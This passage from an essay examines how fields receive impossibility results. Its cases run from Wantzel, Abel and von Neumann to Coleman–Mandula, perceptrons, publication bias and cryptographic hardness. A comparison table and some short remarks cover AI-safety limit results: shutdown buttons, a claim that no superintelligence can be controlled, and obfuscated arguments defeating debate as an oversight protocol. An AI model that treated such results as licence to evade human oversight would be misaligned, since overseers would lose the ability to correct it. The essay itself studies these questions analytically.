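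The exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October, is not on the list. The construction does need "subexponential" hardness, but OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is much too slow to break the construction. Subexponential hardness here means that no attack succeeds in time 2^(n^δ), for some fixed δ above zero that may be very small. The algorithm refutes the hypothesis by running only slightly faster than exponential time, and for large n it still takes far longer than 2^(n^δ) for any δ below 1.

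Local generators are the most exposed of the four. Each output bit restricts a few seed bits, so finding the seed is a satisfiability problem with one variable for each seed bit. The new algorithm solves it in less than exponential time, but not as fast as 2^(n^δ). Solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the power of n shrinks towards zero, would be enough to break every assumption of this kind at once. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that OpenAI's result does not come close to that. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer.

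Other new attacks are also too slow. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) solves LWE in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for some parameter ranges. A Slovak news item by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in time 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))), where b is the number of bits. Faster attacks already existed for the special curves that obfuscation needs.

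In November, Anthropic found a fast quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, plain LWE, which the 2020 construction uses, is apparently still unbroken. A large quantum computer would break the construction anyway, because Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms on elliptic curves.

So the published results leave all four assumptions in place. But confidence in them should probably be lower than it was a year ago, because that confidence came largely from decades of failed attacks by people. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency in December, and outsiders cannot check what those findings affect.

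### The cases side by side

The follow-up column shows how many years passed before someone published a method that used a relaxation of the result or a replacement for what it ruled out.

| Result | Year | Breadth of the claim | Alternative offered with it? | Years to follow-up | What practitioners changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem | 1951 | Every rule for ranking three or more options | No | 19 | Economists largely dropped one line of welfare economics |
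| FLP (agreement between machines) | 1983 | Every deterministic algorithm, if a machine may crash | No | 0 | Systems elect leaders and may stall while the network is erratic |
| CAP | 2000 | Every system that must keep working in a partition | Yes, running systems | 0 | Engineers accepted weaker consistency more readily |
| Obfuscation | 2001 | Every general-purpose obfuscator of the strongest kind | A weaker goal, but no efficient method | 12 | Nothing yet |
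| Reconstruction | 2003 | Every database that gives many accurate answers | Partly | 3 | The Census Bureau changed how it adds noise |
| Shutdown buttons | 2015 | A few proposed utility functions | No | 9 | Nothing visible |
| Fairness | 2016 | Every imperfect risk score, if base rates differ | No | 0 | Most specialists chose calibration; Broward County changed nothing |
| Inferring preferences | 2017 | Inference from behaviour alone | No | 2 | Theorists added assumptions; companies changed little |
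| Uncontrollable AI | 2020 | Every superintelligence | No | None yet | Very little |
| Obfuscated arguments in debate | 2020 | Debates that need long, fragile arguments | No | 4 | Theorists redesigned the protocol |
| Hallucination | 2023 | Calibrated predictors of text | No | 2 | Nothing clearly due to the theorem |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2025 | One method, mainly on one task | Yes, linear probes | 0 | One large team cut back its work |

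Researchers paid attention to the eight of the twelve results that came without an alternative, contrary to the belief that nobody listens until there is one. Economists were disputing Arrow's theorem within a year, and a negative finding changed the direction of the work on debate and on inferring preferences.

The claim that limit results need a constructive follow-up to change practice holds up better for systems in use. When engineers and officials changed a working system, in distributed databases and in the census, they already had a method to change to. They needed one partly because some systems cannot simply be stopped. The Census Bureau, for example, could not stop publishing the census in response to a theorem. People who can simply stop, as the welfare economists did, have less need of a replacement. Having a method is also not enough to change practice. Obfuscation has had a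 method since 2020, but it is far too slow to use, and AI developers have not adopted the incomplete preferences that Thornley and his colleagues trained into small agents in 2024.

### Other explanations of uptake

A narrow claim may be easier to act on. One team learned something definite from the sparse autoencoder results about a method it was using, while the claim that nobody can control AI gave researchers nothing specific to change. But Arrow's theorem, which covers every possible rule, still founded a field.

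Explicit assumptions might matter more than a constructive follow-up, because they show people what they could relax to avoid the limit. They clearly helped with FLP, where researchers relaxed timing, determinism and the goal in turn. CAP is the main counterexample. Engineers adopted it as a slogan two years before anyone stated its assumptions exactly, and they paid less attention to the exact version.

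A live dispute or a product at stake can explain why the fairness theorems spread in months, but not why the 2001 obfuscation theorem redirected cryptographers for two decades when nobody had a secure product to defend. Having a product at stake also doesn't guarantee that a theorem will change practice. Hallucination affects products with an enormous number of users, yet no change in those products is clearly due to the theorem about it.

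On this evidence, an author's standing is a poor explanation for how a result is received. Arrow's book was his doctoral thesis, and Samuelson, one of the most famous economists of the time, lost the argument about it even though he was right on the main point. Michael Fischer is an even better test because he co-wrote both the celebrated FLP paper and the 1982 paper on availability, whose result engineers later had to rediscover.

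Limit results may change practice when they are easy to comply with. This explanation fits CAP, because weaker consistency also made databases faster, and sparse autoencoders, because a linear probe is simpler to build. The census is evidence against it, because adopting differential privacy took the Census Bureau years of work, made its data somewhat less accurate and led to a lawsuit. The Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality may have mattered more than these difficulties.

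Most plausibly, people respond quickly because they have a stake in the answer, and a usable method lets them change a system that has to keep running. Twelve cases can't establish this, because the explanations overlap. CAP, for instance, had a product at stake, a well-known advocate and an easy way to comply, and its history gives no way to separate their effects.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. All twelve are well known, at least within their fields, and a result that everyone ignored would be unlikely to appear in the table. The cases can therefore refute the claim that people always ignore results that offer no alternative, but they can't show how often people ignore them. Constructive follow-ups may also look more common than they are, since later work that builds on a result helps make it famous. A better study would take every limit result from a few old conference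 proceedings and trace what happened to each.

The length of the wait also depends on which work counts as the constructive follow-up. For obfuscation, it is 12 years if the 2013 candidate counts and 19 if only the 2020 construction does. There was no wait for Arrow's theorem if Black's earlier work on single-peaked preferences counts. The AI results have had much less time than the others. Ten years after the 2003 privacy theorem, the Census Bureau had not yet decided to use differential privacy for its main count, so the blank responses to recent AI results may still change.

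## Why are findings without a constructive alternative discounted?

Pierre Wantzel's theorem about ruler and compass is a better case for studying how a community comes to ignore a limit result than the twelve well-known results compared so far, because mathematicians overlooked it for a century. One explanation is that a field may not count impossibility proofs as results. People may also be unwilling to drop a theory until they have another, find it hard to stop using an idea that nothing has replaced, or have little to gain from publishing bad news. These explanations make different predictions. For example, a field's standards can change within a generation, while a quirk of memory that keeps people using an old idea should affect everybody.

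### A theorem that nobody noticed

Greek geometers looked for ways to construct the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube, and to divide any angle into three equal parts, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Wantzel, an engineering student in Paris, proved that no such method exists for either problem.

A construction starts with a line of length 1. Each new point is where two lines, two circles, or a line and a circle cross, and finding it takes at most a quadratic equation. Any constructed length therefore comes from a chain of quadratic equations, each of which may use the solutions of earlier ones. Wantzel argued that the simplest equation with rational coefficients that such a length satisfies must have a degree (the highest power of x in it) that is a power of two, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8.

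A cube with a volume of 2 has a side x for which x³ = 2. If this equation split into simpler ones, one of them would have a fraction as its solution, and no fraction has a cube of 2. So the simplest equation for x has degree 3, which is not a power of two, and no construction can produce x. A single angle that can't be trisected is enough to rule out a general method of trisection. Dividing 60 degrees by three gives 20 degrees, whose cosine c satisfies 8c³ − 6c − 1 = 0, and this equation doesn't split either. Some angles can be trisected, such as a right angle, because 30 degrees is easy to construct.

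Wantzel proved that doubling the cube and trisecting an arbitrary angle are impossible with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Greek geometers had already solved both problems by other means, such as a ruler with two marks on it. Readers of Wantzel's paper therefore already had an alternative method, so if they discounted his proof, it was for some other reason.

In *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, Lützen (2009) found one reference to Wantzel's proof in the nineteenth-century literature on the two problems, in Julius Petersen's Danish doctoral thesis of 1871. Petersen later left Wantzel out of the algebra textbook that made his own version of the proof known. The German mathematician Felix Klein, who knew a lot of history, published lectures on the problems in 1895 and seems never to have heard of Wantzel's proof. General reference works began to credit Wantzel in the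 1930s.

Lützen, a historian of mathematics, first checks the usual reasons for neglect. Wantzel's paper appeared in one of the world's two leading mathematics journals. Its conclusion was not controversial, because most mathematicians had believed it since late antiquity. The proof has a gap, because Wantzel did not rule out repeated solutions to his final equation, in which case the equation could factor after all. But Lützen found no sign that anyone noticed this before Robin Hartshorne pointed it out around 2000, so it can't have put off earlier readers.

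Lützen gives some weight to two other reasons. One is that few people outside Paris knew of Wantzel. He came first in the entrance examinations for both the École Polytechnique and the École Normale, but most of his papers were less than a page long, and he died at 33 after years of overwork, coffee and opium.

The other reason is that many readers probably thought someone had already proved the theorem. In 1754 the historian Jean Étienne Montucla argued that both problems lead to equations with three solutions, while lines and circles cross in fewer than three points. The argument fails because a construction can use many circles one after another. But Montucla later wrote in his influential history of mathematics that "one proves today" that ordinary geometry cannot double the cube.

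Lützen's main explanation is that most mathematicians of the time thought solving a problem meant constructing something. They regarded a proof that no construction existed as a comment about mathematics, useful for telling people to stop looking, rather than as a mathematical result.

### From Gauss's warning to Hilbert's praise

In his *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae* of 1801, Carl Friedrich Gauss showed how to construct a regular polygon whenever the number of sides is a product of different primes of the form 2^m + 1, such as 3, 5 and 17, or such a product doubled any number of times. He also stated that no other regular polygons can be constructed, except the square and those obtained by repeatedly doubling its sides. He gave no complete proof of this second claim, explaining that "the limits of the present work" left no room for one, and mentioned it only to stop readers from wasting time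 on polygons with, say, 7 or 11 sides. Lützen estimates that the proof would have needed ten or twenty pages, which Gauss could have added to a long book if he had thought it as important as the constructions.

*The last chapter of the Disquisitiones of Gauss* (Anderson, Chahal and Top, 2021) examines what Gauss's book proves. When the number of sides is prime, the book contains the main step of the impossibility proof. When the number is divisible by the square of an odd prime, as 9 is, Gauss gives the right reason but no proof. This is the case that matters for trisection, because trisecting a 120-degree angle would give 40 degrees, the angle needed for a regular nine-sided polygon. Anderson and colleagues think Gauss had a complete proof at some point, though maybe not by 1801. He asked for the 17-sided polygon to go on his tombstone, which suggests he was prouder of showing which polygons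 can be constructed than of ruling the others out.

The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel wanted to change what counted as an answer. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, and for almost all of the eighteenth century they believed the fifth degree had one too, according to *Unknown Quantity* (2006), a history of algebra. *Abel Answers the Question of the Quintic* (Rice, 2024) recounts that Abel first thought he had found such a formula. In 1824 he published a proof that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree.

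In a later paper, which Holmboe printed in Abel's *Oeuvres complètes* (1839) after Abel's death, Abel observed that earlier mathematicians had looked for a formula without knowing whether one existed, and could have gone on looking forever if none did. He recommended putting every problem in a form that always has a solution, which here means asking whether a formula is possible instead of asking for the formula. The answer "no" then counts as a solution and deserves a proof as much as "yes" does.

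By the end of the century this view was widely accepted. In *Mathematical Problems*, his address to the international congress in Paris, Hilbert (1900) said that old problems such as squaring the circle had found "fully satisfactory and rigorous solutions, although in another sense than that originally intended". He thought the same could happen outside mathematics, as it had with perpetual motion. After inventors failed to build a perpetual motion machine, scientists asked how the forces of nature must be related if such a machine is impossible. According to Hilbert, that question led them to the law of conservation of energy.

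The timing supports Lützen's explanation. Mathematicians celebrated as soon as Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, although this result was no more useful to them than Wantzel's had been in 1837. But the reception of another of Wantzel's proofs is evidence against the explanation. In 1845 he published a simpler proof of Abel's theorem, which was just as negative as his neglected 1837 proof but became quite well known because a popular algebra textbook reproduced it. Surprise may also have helped, since many mathematicians had expected a formula for solving fifth-degree equations, whereas hardly any expected to double the cube with ruler and compass.

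Surprise can't be the whole explanation either. The Italian mathematician Paolo Ruffini published proofs of the same theorem from 1799 onwards, and other mathematicians took little notice, though his proofs were long and incomplete. Lützen (2019), in *The history of mathematical impossibility*, no longer singles out one main cause for the neglect of Wantzel, but lists three: many mathematicians thought the problems were already settled, many did not value impossibility results highly, and the proof was needlessly complicated. The first two are probably connected, because people who care about a theorem are less likely to assume that somebody has proved it without seeing the proof.

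If standards of this kind explain discounting, it should be rare today among theorists, who have long accepted Hilbert's view, and more common among people whose job is to build things. That roughly fits the history of distributed systems. Researchers treated the FLP theorem as a major result from the start, while Brooker, an engineer, ranked existence proofs above it. Alignment research includes both theorists and builders. Someone who thinks only a working method would solve the alignment problem will read a limit result the way Gauss meant his warning to be read, as advice about how not to spend their time.

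### Dropping a theory with nothing to replace it

Mathematicians did not have to give anything up to accept Wantzel's proof. A finding may get a worse reception if it counts against something people are using.

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that a theory that has become a field's shared framework, or paradigm, is declared invalid "only if an alternative candidate is available to take its place". In his account, scientists reject such a theory only after comparing both it and a rival with nature and with each other, so rejecting one and accepting the other is a single decision.

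Kuhn argued that scientists don't give up a theory until they have another to replace it, because every theory has some results that it doesn't fit. Astronomers knew for half a century that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions, and they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered another. If one such result were enough to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject all their theories all the time. And since a paradigm supplies a field with its problems and methods, people who gave theirs up without taking another would have no scientific work left to do in that field. Kuhn regarded the historical examples in his own book as counterexamples to the usual philosophy of science, but he didn't expect counterexamples alone to defeat it.

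The philosopher Imre Lakatos agreed that a refutation does not oblige anyone to abandon a theory, but he thought Kuhn's account of how scientists change their minds left too little room for reason. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, first published in 1968, he tried to give a rational account. Nobody can test a theory in isolation, because each prediction also relies on other assumptions, such as those about instruments and background conditions. When the prediction fails, the theory's defenders can always blame one of those assumptions.

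Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories developed over time. He thought a programme was doing well if its revisions correctly predicted new facts, and badly if they only explained away old failures. In his view, one theory supersedes another if it accounts for the other's successes and also predicts something new, so calling a theory "falsified" is partly a statement about what alternatives are available.

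Two cases from alignment research look much as Kuhn and Lakatos would expect. The team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after comparing them with linear probes, which did the same job better. When experiments on debate revealed obfuscated arguments, no rival method was ready to replace it, and theorists kept the programme and revised the protocol.

As a universal rule, though, the claim is too strong. *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* formulates it as the claim that accepting an alternative theory is necessary for rejecting the old one. Copernicus looks like a counterexample. He presumably decided that the astronomy he had learned was unacceptable before he had finished working out his own, or he would have had little reason to begin. Kuhn could reply that Copernicus was still using the old astronomy at that stage, but someone can be sure that a theory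 or method is flawed and keep using it until a better one arrives. An outsider who saw only what that person did might wrongly conclude that they had discounted the evidence.

People also abandon goals without a replacement. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine claims to have doubled the cube, trisected the angle, squared the circle or built a perpetual motion machine. It offered no alternative, and it didn't even have a sound proof that the three constructions were impossible. But its members lost nothing by the decision, since the claims came from amateurs and none of the members' own work depended on those goals.

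Kuhn's argument is about theories that scientists need every day. Most limit results in social choice, computer science and AI safety rule out a goal or a method, so his argument applies to them only to the extent that people rely on that goal or method. This would explain why, in the last section, a replacement seemed to matter more for the census and distributed databases, which had to keep running, than for plans that had not been put into practice.

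### The fire in the stationery warehouse

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in individuals, who often keep using a statement in their reasoning after learning that it is false, even when they remember the correction. This is called the continued influence effect.

The usual test is a story that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave to American psychology students in 1994. Participants read short messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in the closet, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first was much more likely to mention the paint and gas when explaining what had happened. The effect size, d, was 1.52, meaning the groups' averages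 differed by about one and a half times the typical spread of scores within a group. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The paint and gas had less influence when the correction came with another cause for the fire.

*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the first experiment online with 44 French speakers, 21 of whom read the version with the false report. Participants answered six questions, each time dividing ten points among four possible explanations. Someone who spread the points evenly would give 15 of the 60 to explanations involving the paint and gas. The control group gave them 15.8 on average, and the group that had read the false report gave them 21.7. The effect size was 0.69, less than half the original. With so few participants, this estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval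 0.08 to 1.29).

The choice of control group seems to matter. Laurent and colleagues discuss two experiments from 2019 in which the control group also read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. The two groups blamed the paint and gas equally often. Merely mentioning an idea may therefore be enough to make people use it, whether or not they ever believed it. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the 2019 participants may instead have taken in the correction better because they had to spend at least ten seconds on each message.

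The most relevant experiment for limit results is by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2015), because it compared a bare denial with an alternative explanation. Participants read about a fictional politician who had left office amid rumours of bribery. Some then read a denial of the rumours, and others read that he had left to take a new job. According to Flynn and Li's summary, the denial did little to reduce false beliefs, even when backed by evidence from a credible source, whereas the new job explanation removed the effect of the rumour. Readers who know that the politician left want to know why, and a bare denial takes away the only explanation they have.

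The effect looks much smaller when the studies are combined. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrected misinformation still had some influence on average, but the correlation was only 0.05 (a d of about 0.1). An earlier meta-analysis of 65 studies, by Walter and Sheila Murphy, gives more support to the idea that people need a replacement explanation. Corrections that gave people a coherent alternative account had a correlation of 0.55 with more accurate beliefs, compared with 0.25 for fact-checking.

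None of these experiments tested researchers on results in their own field, where discounting could be weaker or stronger. A participant reads a made-up story once, in a few minutes, and has no stake in it. A researcher can check each step of a proof and discuss it with colleagues for months, which should make the correction easier to accept. But the researcher may also have spent five years on the method that the proof rules out, which could make it harder to accept.

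The correction in the fire story also leaves a different kind of gap from an impossibility proof. A reader who stops believing that paint caused the fire still needs another cause. There need not be a way to double a cube with ruler and compass, so Wantzel's proof that there is none leaves nothing unexplained, and it shows why every earlier attempt failed. A limit result in alignment leaves a practical gap, because people still want a safe AI system and have one fewer idea of how to get it. It is an open question whether a practical gap affects reasoning in the same way as a missing cause, and we can't settle it from the fire story.

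If the continued influence effect does apply to researchers, they should tend to keep believing whatever they heard first, which may be the limit result itself. Engineers kept repeating "two out of three" for years after Brewer and others had corrected it. The listener who told Aayush Jain that indistinguishability obfuscation didn't exist may be another example. So the effect could explain some over-reading of limit results as well as some discounting.

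### What researchers write up

The explanations so far concern people who have read a limit result. Many negative findings are never read, because the researchers who obtained them don't write them up.

Usually nobody can count unwritten papers. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits found a way to do it in 2014, using an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Researchers compete for a place in the programme, and it keeps a record of every study it accepts. All the studies had therefore passed a review and used good samples, and Franco and her colleagues could look up what became of each one. They followed 221 studies and sorted them by whether the results supported the researchers' hypotheses. Here are the two extremes, leaving out studies with mixed results:

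| | Strong results | Null results |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers wrote a paper | 96% | 35% |
| A journal or book published it | 62% | 21% |

In the studies that Franco and her colleagues examined, null results were published less often than strong ones mainly because researchers never wrote most of them up, rather than because editors rejected them. Among the studies that were written up, about 64 per cent of those with strong results were published, and about 59 per cent of those with null results. When asked why they hadn't written up their null results, 15 of the 26 researchers who explained in detail said they had given up because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves. They may have been too pessimistic. But the null results that were written up were probably the more interesting ones, so the rest might have been rejected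 more often if researchers had submitted them.

The physicist Trodden writes in *Valuing Negativity*, a post for Discover magazine, that referees have sometimes told him that negative results are not interesting enough, and admits that he has similar thoughts as a referee. He makes an exception for no-go theorems, because young physicists take their clearly stated assumptions as a challenge. His example is the Coleman–Mandula theorem of 1967, which seemed to show that symmetries of space and time could not combine with other symmetries in any interesting way. In 1975 three physicists relaxed one assumption about those symmetries and arrived at supersymmetry, which many physicists have worked on ever since.

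Machine learning papers usually get accepted by proposing a method and showing that it beats existing ones on a standard test. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, a 2024 position paper by Florian Karl and three colleagues, argued that this is a poor measure of a paper's worth, gives researchers the wrong incentives, and makes the field less efficient. For example, several groups may try the same bad idea without knowing that others have already failed. The paper called for publishing negative results to become normal in the field.

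In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and many co-authors proposed that machine learning conferences add a "refutations and critiques" track. They argued that conferences inevitably accept some papers that are misleading or wrong, and offer no prominent place to correct them. As an example of what the track might publish, they included a critique of a paper that a leading conference had selected for a talk that year.

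Organisers had already made some room for such work, mostly outside the main conference proceedings. Since 2020, a workshop series called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* has collected good ideas that failed in practice, and researchers who work on language have had their own workshop for negative results. In 2022 a major conference, ICLR, added a track for blog posts about published papers, which can include criticism. These outlets help get failures on record, but a workshop paper or blog post usually does less for a career than a paper in the main proceedings. Conferences also accept some negative papers into their main proceedings, including, in 2026, the study that tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data.

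This applies to some kinds of limit results more than others. A null result usually means that an experiment failed to find an effect, but there may have been none to find, or the sample may have been too small or the measurement too crude. An impossibility proof doesn't have this ambiguity. Lützen points out that any impossibility theorem can also be written as a positive statement. For example, "no cube of a fraction equals 2" can be written as "the cube of every fraction differs from 2". Theorists publish such results without difficulty and sometimes win prizes for them, so the figures from social science are a poor guide to how a theorem will be received.

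A refutation of one paper shows that a particular claim was wrong, while a limit result rules out a whole option, perhaps one that nobody had claimed would work. The proposed track would therefore suit only some limit results.

The evidence applies best to experiments in which a safety technique fails. These are limit results, and they are ambiguous in the same way as null results. Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues noticed that researchers had published few such results about sparse autoencoders. Companies also do much of the research on alignment, and they can withhold a failure for reasons unrelated to referees.

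Unpublished failures distort the judgement of even unbiased readers. Suppose ten teams each test a technique that doesn't work, using a test that gives a false success one time in twenty. The chance that at least one team gets a success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If only one does and publishes it, while the other nine move on, the literature contains one success and no failures. When someone later publishes a failure, readers will weigh it against the earlier success and may well call the evidence mixed, because they don't know about the nine unpublished failures.

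## When is it right to discount an impossibility result?

Researchers sometimes give an impossibility result too much weight. Physicists and computer scientists have more than once dropped a line of work because of a theorem that did not rule it out, and anyone who had trusted those theorems less would have been right. But it is hard to find a good reason for doubt at the time, and the possibility of error is not enough, because it applies to every result.

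### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that determine every result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to exclude them. He wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for any non-statistical description to be possible.

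The proof relies on a rule about averages. Quantum mechanics treats the sum of two quantities as a third quantity, whose average is the sum of the other two averages, even if no experiment can measure the first two together. For example, measuring an electron's spin along a direction x always gives +1 or −1 in suitable units, and so does measuring its spin along a direction y at right angles to x. To measure the sum, physicists tilt a magnet halfway between x and y, and they always get √2 or −√2, about 1.41 or −1.41.

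If hidden variables fix every result, then electrons with the same hidden variables all give the same result, which is also their average. Von Neumann applied the rule about averages to these groups too, so the individual results would have to add up. But adding +1 or −1 to +1 or −1 gives 2, 0 or −2, never 1.41, so he concluded that there can be no hidden variables.

However, the averages can add up for a large collection of electrons without the results adding up for any one of them. Suppose 1,000 electrons all have a spin of +1 along x, while half have +1 along y and half have −1, so the averages are 1 and 0. Quantum mechanics predicts that if we instead measured the sum of the x and y spins, about 854 electrons would give 1.41 and 146 would give −1.41, for an average of 1. Measuring the sum is a separate experiment with the magnet in a different position, so we have no reason to expect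 each electron's three results to add up.

The philosopher Grete Hermann published this criticism in 1935. Dardashti recounts that two physicists who did not know of it still called von Neumann's proof an "early and rather decisive answer" in 1963, eleven years after David Bohm had published a working theory with hidden variables. The physicist John Bell, who also did not know of Hermann's criticism, made it again in 1966 and later called the proof "not merely false but foolish".

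Bub (2010) defends von Neumann in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*. He thinks the rule about averages defines the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together. On this reading, the proof shows that a theory with hidden variables can't represent familiar quantities such as momentum in the way quantum mechanics does, so measurements can't simply reveal values that were already there. Bohm's hidden-variable theory fits this description. A particle in a closed box can be at rest until someone measures its momentum, and the measurement produces the value that the apparatus records.

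Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already define the sum. The rule about averages is therefore a further claim, which could be false for electrons with the same hidden variables. They think von Neumann forgot to consider giving it up. Dennis Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), sides with Bub and argues that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded hidden variables altogether. *Hidden Variables* (2024) suggests that a mistranslated German word may have led readers to mistake an analysis for a proof.

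Both sides accept that von Neumann's theorem, whatever he meant by it, does not rule out theories like Bohm's, so the physicists who cited it as decisive read too much into it. They may have had other reasons for ignoring Bohm. Wolfgang Pauli called Bohm's theory an "uncashable check" because it made no new testable predictions.

After rejecting the proof, Bell kept its rule about averages only for quantities that physicists can measure together, where the rule is hard to deny. A longer argument using this weaker rule still excluded hidden variables for all but the simplest systems. He then questioned an assumption in his own version too, that the result of measuring one quantity does not depend on what else is measured with it.

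### The algebra behind the Coleman–Mandula theorem

Von Neumann had at least written down the assumption that caused the trouble, whereas the Coleman–Mandula theorem of 1967 depended on an unlisted one.

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Some involve space and time, such as moving an experiment ten metres to the left. Others, called internal symmetries, exchange one particle for another, such as a proton for a neutron, because the strong nuclear force acts on both in the same way. If that exchange had nothing to do with space and time, the two particles would have the same mass, but the neutron is about 0.14 per cent heavier. In the 1960s some physicists hoped to explain such differences by merging the two kinds of symmetry. They also wanted to put particles with different spins into a single family, and in 1964 they managed this in a theory that left out relativity.

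Attempts to include relativity failed. Between 1964 and 1967 physicists proved a series of theorems that seemed to explain why, ending with one by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula. It has five conditions, one of which is that only a finite number of particle types lie below any given mass. Under these conditions, the two kinds of symmetry can coexist but cannot affect each other. Coleman and Mandula called one of the conditions "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would weaken or remove it. Dardashti reports that the theorem instead ended most of the discussion, although physicists knew of problems with some of the conditions.

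Physicists got round Coleman and Mandula's result by using a different kind of algebra. Coleman and Mandula took for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, in which two operations A and B combine as AB − BA, which measures how much their order matters. In a graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s, some operations combine as AB + BA instead. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups of physicists used such algebras, at first without realising it, and created supersymmetry. One group had only wanted to explain why the neutrino seemed to have no mass. Supersymmetry's new operations change a particle's spin by a half, and combining two of them as AB + BA can produce a shift in space and time.

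Someone who had examined all five conditions critically in 1967 could still have missed the one that mattered. Even so, the theorem was a good reason to stop trying to merge the symmetries with ordinary Lie algebras, as everyone had been doing. The mistake was to give up the goal as well. It is hard to know how much this held physics back. The difference in mass turned out to have another explanation, which is that protons and neutrons are made of quarks. By 2025, experiments had found none of the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts.

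Dardashti lists other theorems in physics that people found ways around. For example, a 1981 theorem showed that particles like neutrinos could not be simulated on a grid of points, but in the early 1990s physicists did so by giving the grid an extra dimension. He suggests that one could argue from this history alone that physicists may find ways around today's no-go theorems too. But we can't tell from such a list how many theorems have held up, so it is a weak reason to doubt any particular one.

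### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form, each unit processes part of a picture and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights, and Rosenblatt's learning method was guaranteed to find weights that gave the right answers if such weights existed.

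A perceptron multiplies each unit's output by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) examined when there are weights and a threshold that make its answers correct. Suppose a picture has two squares, each black or white, and the machine should answer "yes" only if exactly one is black. Each unit sees one square and outputs 1 if it is black and 0 if it is white. Call the weights v and w and the threshold t. Since the answer must be "no" when both squares are white, t can't be below 0. Since it must be "yes" when only one is black, v and w must each be above t. Then v + w is above 2t, and so above t, and the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both squares are black.

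A third unit connected to both squares solves this problem, but Minsky and Papert proved that larger pictures need units connected to more squares. At least one unit must be connected to every square to compute whether the number of black squares is odd, and some unit must be connected to more squares as the picture grows to compute whether a shape is all in one piece. A machine like this therefore gains little from having many simple units.

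Minsky and Papert's theorems are about machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. With more layers, units with only two inputs each can decide whether the number of black squares is odd. For four squares, one unit in the first part of the network checks whether exactly one of the first two is black, another part does the same for the last two, and the next layer checks whether exactly one of those answers is "yes". Minsky and Papert knew that their proofs did not cover networks with many layers. Their intuitive judgement was that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile", and they called it an important problem to find out whether they were right.

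Many people nevertheless came to believe that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) argues that the proofs did not settle the matter by themselves. Neural network researchers already knew that one layer was not enough, and their main difficulty was that nobody had a good way to train several. In Olazaran's account, the pessimistic reading became the official one because a rival approach, programming computers to manipulate symbols, was gaining funding and authority. The official history changed again in the 1980s, when researchers learned to train networks with several layers.

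A funder in 1969 could reasonably have decided against funding neural networks, because there was no training method and computers were slow. These were practical judgements that a new method or a faster computer could overturn, but presenting them as the result of a proof made them look permanent.

### Hardness results that depend on a conjecture

Some hardness results come with a clear warning because they depend on a conjecture. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that computer scientists couldn't be completely confident in several conjectures they relied on, but were unlikely to disprove them soon. He gave two examples of problems that are hard if these conjectures are true.

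The edit distance between two texts is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other. The standard method for calculating it takes about n² steps for texts of n letters. A stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, known as SETH, is roughly the conjecture that no method for solving logical formulas with long clauses is much faster than trying every possibility. If SETH is true, no method can calculate edit distance in n^1.99 steps, or in n raised to any other fixed power below 2.

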